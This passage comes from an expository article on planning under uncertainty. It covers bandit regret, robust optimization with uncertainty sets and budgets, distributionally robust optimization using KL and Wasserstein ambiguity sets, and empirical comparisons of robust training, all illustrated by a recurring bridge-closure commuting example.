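Prediction errors were larger in unfamiliar scenes, but within each condition they were similar for plans that succeeded and plans that failed, so they were little help in predicting failure. Another model, TD-MPC2, succeeded only 12% of the time even on expert data. Maes and colleagues think its planned actions led to situations outside the training data, where its predictions were wrong. TD-MPC2 did well on other tasks when it could try actions and learn from the results.

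A planner can have a low success rate even when its world model is good. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) divides a planner's failure rate into model error, the lowest failure rate any planner could achieve with the same model and amount of computation, and search error, the rest. If one planner fails 50% of the time and another fails 30% with the same model and computation, at least 20 percentage points of the first planner's failure rate are search error. Some of the drops in the table could therefore come from the search. The new starting positions and goals may also have been harder to begin with.

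### Learning by repeated choice

A planner that can try its options doesn't have to rely on a fixed record. In a multi-armed bandit problem, it repeatedly chooses among options whose average results are unknown, and observes only the result of the option it picks. Its regret grows whenever it picks an option with a worse average result than the best one.

Suppose two roads differ by 3 minutes on average, and individual trip times have a standard deviation of 6 minutes. In the long run, algorithms with the lowest possible average regret take the slower road about 8 ln T times in T trips. Over 10,000 trips, that is about 74 times, which adds about 220 minutes in total.

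*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proved that algorithms tuned to this minimum have heavy-tailed regret. The probability that the regret exceeds a large amount x falls roughly as 1/x, so a regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely. The most likely cause is early bad luck. If the faster road is slow on its first few trips, the algorithm switches to the other road and rarely checks again. It could then lose close to 30,000 minutes over 10,000 trips.

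Wrong assumptions about randomness can raise even the average regret. If travel times on the faster road vary more than the algorithm assumes, or if slow days tend to follow each other, the average regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of trips rather than to its logarithm.

More exploration makes large losses rarer. If the algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of a regret above x falls roughly as 1/x^(1+b). With twice the exploration, a regret ten times as large is about a hundred times less likely. In the example, doubling exploration means about 74 more trips on the slower road, which add 220 minutes of travel. Averaged over 10,000 trips, that is just over one second per trip.

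This protects against bad luck and wrong assumptions about randomness, but not against a regime change. After 10,000 trips, the minimum-regret algorithm tries the slower road only about once in 1,250 trips. If that road improved, the algorithm could take years to detect the change.

Simple averaging can also make a planner slow to react when its top-ranked option gets worse. Suppose a planner has recorded 10,000 bridge trips averaging 30 minutes, and trips take 120 minutes after the bridge closes. If it ranks routes by the average of all recorded trips, it will send more than 700 trips to the bridge before the bridge's average exceeds the valley road's 36 minutes. If it averages only the latest 100 trips, the bridge's average will exceed 36 minutes after seven delayed trips. The shorter record is less precise in calm conditions, with an error of 0.6 minutes instead of 0.06. It also can't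 help the first drivers to reach the closed bridge, because the planner detects the closure from their delays.

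## What does protection cost when the possible changes can be bounded?

A planner that learns of a closure from delayed drivers can't help those drivers. To protect them, it has to choose a plan beforehand that still works if conditions change, so it needs some idea of how much conditions can change. Robust optimization is for planners that can state such limits, for example that a material's quality may drop by up to 2%, but don't know how likely each value within the limits is. The planner looks for the best plan that works for every value within the limits.

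### Why the best plan has no margin

Many planners use linear programs, which choose quantities that maximize a weighted sum, such as profit, while keeping other weighted sums, such as spending or storage, within limits. *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, gives the example of a drug company with a budget of $100,000 that can extract an active agent from two raw materials. A gram of the agent costs $10,000 from material I and $9,995 from material II. Under the most profitable plan, the company buys only material II, makes 17,552 packs and earns $8,820.

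This plan spends the whole budget and uses all of the agent. If a plan left some of every resource unused, the company could make a few more packs and earn more. The best plan therefore lies on the boundary of what is feasible, where at least one constraint is tight, meaning it has no margin. If the program has a best plan and the boundary has corners, at least one best plan is at a corner. A corner has at least as many tight constraints as there are quantities to choose, counting the constraints that no quantity can be negative.

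An error in the wrong direction breaks a tight constraint. If errors are equally likely in both directions, this happens half the time. A plan with ten tight constraints and independent errors satisfies all ten about once in 1,024 cases.

In the example, the agent content varies by up to 0.5% in material I and up to 2% in material II. The optimizer chose material II because the agent is 0.05% cheaper in that form. When material II is at its weakest, the company makes 2% fewer packs from material it has already paid for, and its profit falls by 21% to $6,929.

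### Ninety test problems

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined how common this problem is in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection for testing solvers. Their later paper, *Robust optimization* (2002), describes the procedure. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact. They assumed other coefficients, such as −8.598819, came from measurements or forecasts and were slightly wrong. They solved each program as written and then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%.

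In 13 of the 90 programs, the supposedly optimal plan then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its limit. The violation exceeded 100% in six of them and reached 210,000% in the worst case, a program called PILOT4.

One of PILOT4's 410 constraints shows how this can happen. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. Under the optimal plan, the sum consists of one positive term of 104,958.3 and seven negative terms that add up to −104,934.9, so it only just meets the minimum. If the seven uncertain coefficients are each wrong by 0.1%, the sum can change by 104.9, about four and a half times the required minimum. With random errors of up to that size, the plan violated the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, and by more than 150% of the minimum in 18% of them. (The 2002 article gives the error as 0.01%, but the arithmetic matches the 0.1% in the later book.)

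Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed plans that satisfy the constraints for all errors of up to 0.1%. None of these plans lost more than 1% of the original objective value, so the programs had solutions that were almost as good and much safer. A solver that takes the data as exact does not favor these plans, because a safety margin does not improve the objective value.

The study is limited because most of the plans passed the test and the researchers inferred which coefficients were uncertain from how the numbers looked, not from known errors. An error of 0.1% is also tiny compared with a bridge closure that quadruples a travel time. The study is good evidence that small errors can ruin an optimized plan and that a plan can be protected against them with little loss of performance, but it doesn't show how much performance a plan would lose if it were protected against a regime change.

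### The robust counterpart of one constraint

Suppose a plan x₁, …, xₙ has to satisfy

Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b,

and each true coefficient can lie anywhere between aⱼ − dⱼ and aⱼ + dⱼ. These ranges form the uncertainty set, the set of data values that the plan must withstand. (An ambiguity set, by contrast, contains probability distributions.)

For a given plan, the left side is largest when every coefficient is wrong in the harmful direction, which means too high where xⱼ is positive and too low where it is negative. Each term then grows by dⱼ|xⱼ|. The plan satisfies the constraint for all possible data exactly when

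Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

This is the robust counterpart of the constraint. The second sum is a safety margin that grows as the plan relies more on uncertain items. To keep the program linear, the planner replaces each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and requires −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ. If the costs are uncertain, the planner minimizes a number t and requires the cost to be at most t for all data in the set.

Allen Soyster proposed this kind of protection in 1973. Researchers ignored it until about 1997, according to Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012).

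The wording of a constraint matters more once the data are uncertain. No fixed supply can equal every possible demand, so a program that requires supply to equal demand has no robust solution. Ben-Tal and colleagues advise requiring supply to be at least as large as demand, which allows slack in the form of a surplus.

For the drug company, the robust counterpart assumes the lowest agent content for both materials. The resulting plan buys only material I and earns $8,295 for any content within the limits. The price of robustness is $525, or about 6% of the profit forecast for the original plan. Only about $48 of this comes from switching materials, and the other $477 is the cost of allowing for a shortfall of up to 0.5% in material I's agent content. If material II were at its weakest in more than about 28% of batches, the robust plan would also earn more on average than the original.

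The amount of performance given up for protection varies widely between problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 article includes two engineering examples, a truss (a frame of thin bars) and an antenna made of 40 rings. In the table, a truss's "give" is its compliance, which measures how much it deforms under a load.

| Problem | Protection against | Unprotected plan when errors occur | Cost of protection |
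|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Agent content up to 0.5% or 2% low | Profit falls by 21% | 6% of profit |
| Truss | Additional loads of up to 10% of the main load | Give rises from 1 to more than 3,360 | Give under the main load rises by 0.24% |
| Antenna | Errors of 0.1% in the settings of the rings | Stray signal rises from 0.018 to between 97 and 536 | Stray signal rises from 0.018 to 0.065 or 0.110 |

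The researchers tried two uncertainty sets for the antenna, and each gave a different loss in performance. The smaller loss comes from the set that leaves out cases in which many errors are extreme at once.

Protection makes the antenna's stray signal at least 3.6 times as strong as the original design's 0.018, but nobody could achieve 0.018 in practice because it requires perfect settings. By contrast, drivers who use the bridge do get 30-minute trips until it closes, so they would actually lose 6 minutes by taking the valley road.

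### A budget for errors

A plan that allows for every coefficient being at its worst pays for a combination that may be very unlikely. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, the authors call Soyster's version extremely conservative for this reason. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim offered an alternative in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Their planner chooses a number Γ and protects the plan against any Γ coefficients being at their worst at once. The constraint becomes

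Σ aⱼxⱼ + (sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

Setting Γ to 0 gives the original constraint, and setting it to n gives full protection. The program stays linear because the sum of the Γ largest margins equals the smallest value of

Γz + Σ max(dⱼ|xⱼ| − z, 0)

over all z ≥ 0. If the margins are 5, 3, 2 and 1 and Γ is 2, for example, z = 3 gives 6 + 2 = 8, which is the sum of 5 and 3. The solver chooses z together with the plan.

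Suppose a delivery van makes 100 short trips a day, each of which normally takes 4 minutes but can take up to a minute more or less. Without protection, the planner allows 400 minutes. Protecting against delays on all 100 trips requires 500 minutes, and protecting against delays on any 30 of them (Γ = 30) requires 430.

More than 30 trips can be slow on the same day, but fast trips partly make up for them. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of violating the constraint is at most

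e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

To see why, let ξⱼ be the error in coefficient j as a fraction of the largest possible error, counted as positive if it is harmful. The constraint can fail only if the total harm exceeds the sum of the Γ largest margins. Dividing by the smallest of those margins shows that this requires

Σ wⱼξⱼ > Γ,

where wⱼ is 1 for the Γ coefficients with the largest margins and between 0 and 1 for the rest. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel, so this sum is rarely much larger than √n, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent variables, gives the bound. For the van, it is e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%.

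For a bound of 1%, Γ has to be about 3√n, where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. With 10 coefficients, Γ is 9.6, which is almost full protection. With 100 it is about 30, and with 10,000 it is about 300, or 3% of the coefficients. The budget therefore saves most when a constraint contains many small, separate uncertainties.

In one of Bertsimas and Sim's examples, a planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items under a weight limit, and each item's weight may be wrong by up to 10%. Full protection lowers the value of the load by 5.5%. With Γ = 25.5, the loss is only 1.09%, and a sharper version of the bound puts the chance of an overload at no more than about 4.2%. Raising Γ to 36.8 increases the loss to 1.54% and lowers the bound to 0.57%, about a seventh of what it was.

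This guarantee depends on the errors being independent, but a regime change often affects many coefficients at once. If a bridge closure pushes traffic onto all the van's streets and adds a minute to every trip, the van needs 500 minutes, which is 70 over its 430-minute limit. The probability of this overrun is the probability of such a closure, which can be far above 1.1%.

Planners can represent a shared cause directly, because in the general form Ben-Tal and colleagues use, one uncertain quantity can shift several coefficients together. If a closure changes coefficient j by up to sⱼ, in proportion to its severity, protecting against it adds a margin of |Σ sⱼxⱼ| to the constraint. For the van, this margin is 100 minutes. But the planner has to know that these trips depend on the same bridge.

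### Worst time or largest regret?

The three-route example has only two possible conditions, so a planner can compare the routes directly.

| Route | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Worst time | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 30 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Valley road | 36 | 45 | 45 | 6 |
| Ring road | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Minimizing the worst travel time selects the ring road. The robust counterpart, which minimizes a number t that must be at least as large as the travel time in both conditions, gives the same answer. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces this kind of rule to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Minimizing the largest regret selects the valley road. Lecture slides from cemmap, a research centre for econometrics, credit this rule to Leonard Savage.

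Neither rule uses the probability of a closure. If the bridge is closed less than 7.4% of the time, crossing it gives the shortest average trip, so following either rule makes the average trip longer in exchange for protection.

Under the worst-time rule, an option's performance in calm conditions doesn't matter unless those conditions are its worst case. A driver using this rule would take the ring road even if the bridge normally took one minute. The regret rule also counts the time a driver loses in calm conditions by not taking the faster route. If a closure made the bridge trip take 45 minutes instead of 120, the bridge's largest regret would be 5 minutes, and a driver using the regret rule would take it. A driver using the worst-time rule would still take the ring road.

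But adding an option that nobody takes can change which option the regret rule selects. Suppose the city adds a bus that normally takes 60 minutes but only 34 during a closure, when it gets its own lane. The best possible time during a closure falls from 40 to 34 minutes, which raises the valley road's largest regret to 11. The largest regret is still 10 for the ring road and is 30 for the bus, so the rule now selects the ring road. The bus doesn't change which road the worst-time rule selects. A planner that minimizes regret should therefore check that every option on its list is realistic.

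### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Drivers on the ring road lose 10 minutes a trip to protection they may never need. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski discuss this objection in their paper on uncertain linear programs, and reply that some constraints allow no violation. For example, a chemical plant can't use more of an intermediate product than the previous stage made. This reply applies to physical limits and to failures that kill people, but a late arrival at work is usually tolerable.

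Ben-Tal and colleagues also argue that probabilities mean less to people who face a risk only once. Someone who plays a lottery every week can expect results to average out, but a saver retires only once. Commuters make thousands of trips, but if closures are lasting, those trips may all fall within one or two regimes, so commuters may be closer to the saver. Probabilities are still useful if the planner has them, because someone who faces a risk once can reasonably prefer a 1% chance of ruin to a 10% chance.

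Another reply is that the planner can adjust the amount of protection. Engineers already make parts of a bridge 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require, and a planner can likewise enlarge or shrink the uncertainty set. The planner can solve the program for several values of Γ and show the people affected how much each level of protection worsens the objective value. They still have to choose a level, and without any idea of how likely the errors are, they can compare only these losses.

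Some of the caution comes from fixing the whole plan in advance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe a small program with two uncertain coefficients that always add up to 2. A planner who could wait to see the coefficients could always find a plan that satisfies the constraints with an objective value of 1. But the right plan depends on which coefficient is larger, so no plan fixed in advance works for every pair, and the robust counterpart has no solution.

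In *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski let some decisions depend on data that arrive later. The planner then chooses rules, such as how much to reorder after each month's sales, instead of fixed quantities. The best rules are usually too hard to compute, but the problem often becomes manageable if each decision has to be a constant plus fixed multiples of the observed data. They report that such rules can greatly reduce excess caution, most notably in inventory management.

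The equivalent for commuters is to take the ring road if they hear before leaving that the bridge is closed, and the bridge otherwise. This rule has the same worst travel time as the ring road and a largest regret of zero, so protection adds no travel time as long as both roads remain available and the news arrives in time. Keeping options open can therefore replace some of the margin that a fixed plan would need.

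### Changes outside the stated bounds

Ben-Tal and colleagues state that, under their basic method, the planner is responsible "when, and only when" the data lie within the uncertainty set. The drug company's robust plan withstands a drop of 0.5% in the agent content of material I. If the supplier changes its process and the content drops by 2%, output falls by about 1.5% and profit falls by about 17%, to roughly $6,850, which is slightly less than the unprotected plan earns in its own bad case.

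An extended method, the globalized robust counterpart, also limits the damage outside the set. The plan must satisfy the constraint for all data in the normal range, and the violation may grow by at most α for each unit of distance beyond that range. Suppose the van's trips normally take up to 5 minutes, and the planner wants each further minute per trip to cause at most 60 minutes of total delay. The van can then make only 60 trips a day instead of 100. The method limits how fast losses grow, but the planner still has to know which quantities can change.

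Protection against listed dangers can also increase exposure to unlisted ones. Suppose a flood makes the ring road take 100 minutes and leaves the other routes unaffected. Drivers who followed the worst-time rule have spent an extra 10 minutes a trip to guard against a bridge closure, and now they are the only ones delayed. If the planner had included the flood, the worst times would have been 120 minutes for the bridge, 45 for the valley road and 100 for the ring road, so the rule would have selected the valley road.

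Planners that take their limits from past data can miss the bridge closure in the same way. Suppose that while the bridge is open, trip times on all three routes have a standard deviation of 6 minutes. If the planner allows for two standard deviations above the usual times, the worst times are 42 minutes for the bridge, 48 for the valley road and 52 for the ring road, so the worst-time rule selects the bridge. With four standard deviations, the worst times are 54, 60 and 64, and the rule still selects the bridge, because widening all the ranges equally never changes the order of the routes. The rule selects another route only if the planner allows for over 6 minutes more delay on the bridge than on that route, and the record of open days gives no reason to do so.

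## How can a planner hedge when the shock is missing from its data?

Robust optimization uses limits on the data and ignores how likely each value within them is. A planner that has probabilities but doesn't fully trust them can use distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It starts from a reference distribution, usually the record itself, and puts all distributions close to it into an ambiguity set. It then picks the option x with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution Q in the set:

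min over x of [ max over Q of E_Q(loss of x) ].

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

In the three-route example with fixed travel times, a distribution is specified by its closure probability. A higher closure probability increases the expected times of the bridge and valley trips and reduces no others, so the worst distribution in the ambiguity set is the one with the highest closure probability, q. The set therefore affects the recommendation only through q. The planner recommends the bridge if q is below the break-even value of 7.4%, and one of the other roads otherwise.

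### Reweighting the record

A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution P and another distribution Q, it is

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z)/P(z)),

where z runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and the ambiguity set contains every Q for which it is at most r, the radius.

The set contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one requires a search over only one number, t. If X is the loss, the dual formula in Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, amounts to

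max over Q of E_Q(X) = min over t > 0 of (1/t)[ln E_P(e^(tX)) + r].

The formula follows from a result by Donsker and Varadhan, which implies that t·E_Q(X) is at most KL(Q, P) + ln E_P(e^(tX)) for every Q and every positive t. Inside the set, KL(Q, P) is at most r, so dividing by t gives an upper bound on the expected loss. The smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case expected loss. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(tX), which gives long trips more weight and short trips less.

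When r is small, ln E_P(e^(tX)) is close to tμ + t²σ²/2, where μ is the mean loss and σ² its variance. The expression to minimize is then μ + tσ²/2 + r/t. It is lowest at t = √(2r)/σ, which gives

worst-case mean ≈ μ + √(2rσ²).

The approximation is exact for normally distributed losses. DRO with a small KL set is therefore close to ordinary planning with a penalty for variability.

Suppose trip times on each route have a standard deviation of 6 minutes and the planner has 200 days of data. With r = 0.0068, the penalty is 0.7 minutes, and the worst-case mean equals the usual 95% upper confidence limit for the average trip time. All three routes get the same penalty, so the bridge still ranks first.

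### Why an unseen closure keeps a probability of zero

In the dual formula, E_P(e^(tX)) is an average over recorded trips, so a 120-minute trip that isn't in the record adds nothing to it. If the longest recorded bridge trip took 50 minutes, the worst-case mean can't exceed 50, however large r is. This is because KL(Q, P) is infinite if Q gives a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P, so no KL set around P contains such a Q.

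Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, also misses the shock when a planner computes it from a record that doesn't contain one. Suppose the bridge is closed 2% of the time. The slowest 5% of bridge trips then include all the closures, and with fixed travel times they average 66 minutes, compared with 39.6 for the valley road and 40 for the ring road. A planner that minimizes CVaR therefore picks the valley road. Now suppose the record has no closures and travel times on every route are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The slowest 5% of trips on each route then take about 12.4 minutes longer than that route's average, so the planner picks the bridge because it has the lowest average.

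Some definitions of fragility also miss shocks that are absent from the data. *Stress-Aware Learning under KL Drift via Trust-Decayed Mirror Descent* (Nixon, 2025) defines a decision's fragility as its largest expected excess loss over a KL set. If travel times are fixed and the data contain no closures, the bridge's fragility is zero under this definition, even though a closure lengthens the trip by 90 minutes.

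Even a tiny closure probability in the reference distribution makes a large difference. The table shows the highest closure probability in a KL set with r = 0.1.

| Closure probability in the reference distribution | Highest closure probability in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 8.1% |

According to *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026), the highest probability approaches r/ln(1/p) as the reference probability p goes to zero, so it shrinks very slowly. A set based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability, amplifies rare events much less. With the same penalty for variability, it would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million closure to less than 0.05%.

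### Moving probability to unseen events

The Wasserstein distance allows a planner to consider events outside the record. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The distance between them is the least effort needed to turn one pile into the other, where effort is the amount of sand times how far it moves. If an open day and a closed day are a distance D apart, a set of radius r allows closure probabilities up to

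q = p + r/D,

which is above zero even if p is zero.

Ganguly and Křetínský compared the KL and Wasserstein measures on a problem with five states, one of them a catastrophe with a reference probability of zero. The average value was 57.5 under the reference distribution. With a radius of 0.25 for both sets, the worst distribution in the KL set lowered the average to −3.4 by reweighting the other four states. The worst distribution in the Wasserstein set lowered it to −345 by moving 40% of the probability to the catastrophe. The sizes of these drops aren't comparable, because a radius of 0.25 means something different for each measure. But every distribution in the KL set would have given the catastrophe zero probability at any radius.

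Total variation also allows unseen events. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the same test, it moved 25% of the probability to the catastrophe. It treats all unseen events as equally near, so the planner needs a list of possible events but no distances between them. But Kuhn and colleagues note that most research on total-variation sets excludes events with a reference probability of zero, so a planner using those sets would again ignore shocks missing from its data.

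### When does a closure count as near?

A Wasserstein set penalizes options whose loss rises steeply as conditions change. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case mean loss is at most the ordinary mean loss plus r, the radius of the set, times the steepest slope of the loss. That slope depends on how the distance between conditions is defined, so a planner has to decide what the distance measures.

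Measuring distance in recorded travel time gives every route the same penalty, because one more minute of travel is one more minute of loss on any road, so every slope is 1. The distance can instead measure the share of the bridge's capacity that is lost, from 0 when it is open to 1 when it is closed. If delays grow in proportion to that share, the slopes are 90 minutes for the bridge, 9 for the valley road and 0 for the ring road. These equal the falls from calm to shock value, so the penalty is the radius times the fragility.

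| Route | Calm time | Worst-case mean, distance in minutes (r = 2) | Worst-case mean, distance in lost bridge capacity (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 30 | 32 | 39 |
| Valley road | 36 | 38 | 36.9 |
| Ring road | 40 | 42 | 40 |

Only the second distance changes the recommendation. To use it, someone has to know that the bridge can close and how a closure would affect each route.

A distance that doesn't distinguish between the options can leave the agent's decision unchanged, as Ganguly and Křetínský's own bridge example shows. Sprinting across the bridge subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and crawling subtracts 20. Reaching the other side adds 100, and falling subtracts 1,000. Crawling is always safe, but sprinting is safe only if the environment is benign. With their Wasserstein set, the agent sprints once it is about 98.3% confident that the environment is benign. An agent that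 maximized expected reward would switch at the same point. The set allows the probability of a fall to rise by the same amount for both actions, so the penalties cancel out.

Near misses can provide evidence about an event that never happened. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) shows that the worst-case probability of an event equals the reference probability of coming within a certain distance of it, which grows with the radius of the Wasserstein ball. In 1980, a ship hit a pier of the Baltimore bridge and the fender stopped it. Travel times may have looked ordinary that day, so a distance based on them would place the day far from a collapse, while one based on the force on the piers might place it nearby.

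The freedom to move probability can also make a plan too cautious. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) addresses this by adding to the Wasserstein distance a KL term that limits how much the relative probability of a rare event can grow. But the usual KL term also rules out events with a reference probability of zero, so a planner using it must first add the closure to the reference distribution.

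### What a record without closures can rule out

Planners can also bound p directly from the record. If each day is an independent draw, the chance of 200 open days in a row is (1 − p)^200. That chance falls to 5% at p = 1.5%, so 1.5% is the 95% upper bound on p. Even at that value, the bridge averages 31.3 minutes and the valley road 36.1, so 200 open days are enough to justify choosing the bridge.

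If conditions persist for years, the 200 days may count as a single observation. Replacing the exponent 200 with 1 gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

Many records fall between these extremes. Suppose collapses occur at random at a constant average rate, and each removes the crossing for six years, roughly as in Baltimore. The Key Bridge stood for 47 years, and a record of that length without a collapse gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/47, or 0.064 collapses per year of standing. At that rate, a bridge would stand for about 16 years between collapses and be missing 28% of the time. A planner that protected against this possibility would choose the valley road. It would take about 225 years without a collapse to bring the upper bound on the share of time missing below 7.4%.

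Waiting that long is impractical, so a planner that wants a tighter bound needs outside information, such as the ship-strike calculation.

### Adding the missing event

The simplest way to include a closure is to mix a stress scenario into the reference distribution. If P is the record and S the scenario, the new reference is

(1 − ε)P + εS,

where ε is the scenario's weight. Watson and Holmes describe a more general version, in which S can be any distribution from a chosen class and ε expresses how wrong the planner thinks P might be. With a single closure scenario, ε is just the closure probability.

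A planner that is unsure of the weight can put a KL set around the mixture. With ε = 1% and r = 0.1, the highest closure probability is 8.1%. The worst-case averages are then 37.2 minutes for the bridge, 36.7 for the valley road and 40 for the ring road, so the planner recommends the valley road. The planner can also add the flood that makes the ring road take 100 minutes, again with a weight of 1%. This raises the ring road's worst-case average to 44.8 minutes. The other two averages don't change, because DRO evaluates each route under the distribution that is worst for that route.

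The weights usually have to come from experts. Watson and Holmes quote the statistician James Berger's view that nobody can specify such probabilities exactly, especially in limited time. But an exact number matters to the choice of route only if the experts' range includes the break-even value. If their range is 2% to 12%, DRO uses 12% and selects the valley road, while the midpoint of 7% narrowly favours the bridge. Researching the closure risk further is then more useful than measuring calm travel times more precisely. Neither scenarios nor expert probabilities help with an event nobody thinks of.

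### Choosing the radius

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reviews several ways to choose the radius from data. Statistical bounds can make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, but they can be conservative. Alternatives include resampling the data and testing several radii on held-out data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) says a planner can also treat the radius as a design choice, and suggests getting starting values from conformal prediction, a method that sets error margins from past prediction errors. A radius chosen this way does not guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

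Data-based methods for choosing the radius are limited by what the record contains. Held-out days from a calm period include no closures, so testing on them can't show how large the radius should be for a closure. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the data grow. Such a radius protects against overfitting but not against a large shift. The longer the bridge stays open, the more data accumulate and the smaller the radius gets, even though a possible regime change is just as large.

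Li and colleagues derive a bound on the extra loss under the new conditions. One part of the bound is proportional to the distance between the new distribution and the nearest distribution in the set, so it falls as the radius grows. Another part is a penalty for caution, which rises with the radius. To balance the two, a planner needs to know something about how far conditions may shift. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without any such information.

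In robust satisficing, the planner decides how much calm-condition performance it is willing to give up instead of choosing a radius. It sets an acceptable expected loss τ for the reference distribution and picks the option whose loss beyond τ grows most slowly as conditions move away from that distribution. In the three-route example, the closure probability measures the shift. A planner that accepts 36 minutes in calm conditions can choose the bridge or the valley road. To stay within the limit for every closure probability, it would have to allow 84 extra minutes per unit of shift for the bridge but only 9 for the valley road, so it picks the valley road. A planner that accepts 40 minutes picks the ring road.

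In Li and colleagues' analysis, DRO does better when the planner knows the size of a shift but not its direction, while satisficing can do better when the planner knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. A planner that knows the bridge might close, but not how often, may be closer to the second case.

The radius can also change over time. Nixon proves that, in stable conditions, a constant bias towards caution can cause losses that grow in proportion to time. Ganguly and Křetínský make the radius depend on how uncertain the agent still is about its environment, so it shrinks as the agent learns. Their method suits an environment whose hidden type stays fixed. If the regime ends after a long calm period, though, the agent may be very confident and the radius very small.

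### Does robust training beat ordinary training?

Machine-learning researchers use DRO to train prediction models, minimizing the worst average error over an ambiguity set instead of the average error. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares the two approaches on five tabular datasets of people or transactions. The scores below are averages over the five datasets, both overall and for the group on which the model does worst.

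| Training method | Overall score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (ordinary decision trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| χ² set | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL set | 69.0 | 43.2 |

All three robust methods lowered the overall score by two to four points, and only the χ² method beat XGBoost on the worst group. The effect also varied between datasets. Compared with the ordinary neural network, the KL method raised the worst-group score by almost 10 points on online shopper data but lowered it by 9 on loan default data.

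Other results are more favourable. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), training with a KL set reduced prediction errors on shifted test data by 36.1% relative to ordinary training, compared with 24.0% for a Wasserstein set. The KL set did better even though it can't account for unseen events. The paper suggests that the Wasserstein method had to rely on approximations and may have prepared for overly extreme cases. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) tested its own robust method against others on 14 tabular datasets, and it ranked first on more of them than any other method. Some of these datasets have shifts, but others have unbalanced classes or extreme values, so the overall result doesn't separately measure protection against shifts.

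Robust training can help even without a shift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reports gains of roughly 2 to 11% in tests with artificial perturbations. In one set of tests, the gain was 9.7% with no shift and 4.8% at the highest shift probability, so part of the benefit probably comes from reducing overfitting.

Gains tend to be smaller on real shifts. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested DRO and related methods on predicting hospital deaths and which customers would leave a company, and found only modest improvements over ordinary training. The customer data were harder because marketing campaigns and new habits had changed how customers behaved, not just which customers were in the data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well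 on controlled datasets but often did less well on real ones. Spurious correlations were harder to handle than other shifts, even when several of those other shifts occurred at once.

These tests mostly change the mix of familiar groups or perturb familiar data, so they give little evidence on whether robust training would protect users from an event absent from the training data, such as a first bridge closure.

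## How should a planner divide people among options?

The hedging methods so far recommend one route to everyone, whatever ambiguity set the planner chooses. A planner with many users can also split them between routes. Splitting helped against an attacker who picks which route to hit. When closures happen by chance, it can shorten the average trip only if travel times depend on how many people take a route, as they do when users compete for something scarce, such as a way out once the bridge has closed.

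### A thousand travellers and one exit

Suppose 1,000 travellers have to choose between the bridge and the ring road before they know whether the bridge is open. The bridge takes 30 minutes when open, and the ring road always takes 40. The bridge is closed on 15% of days. On those days, up to 300 of the people who chose it can turn off at the last exit and arrive in 40 minutes, while the rest take 120. The planner cares only about average travel time.

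The first 300 people on the bridge save 10 minutes when it is open and lose nothing when it is closed. Each further user gains an expected 8.5 minutes (85% of 10) but loses an expected 12 (15% of 80). The best plan therefore puts 300 people on the bridge.

| People on the bridge | Average trip, minutes | Longest trip in a closure, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.9 | 120 |
| 500 | 38.15 | 120 |
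| 300 | 37.45 | 40 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |

The best plan also removes the two-hour trips, although nobody in the example is averse to risk.

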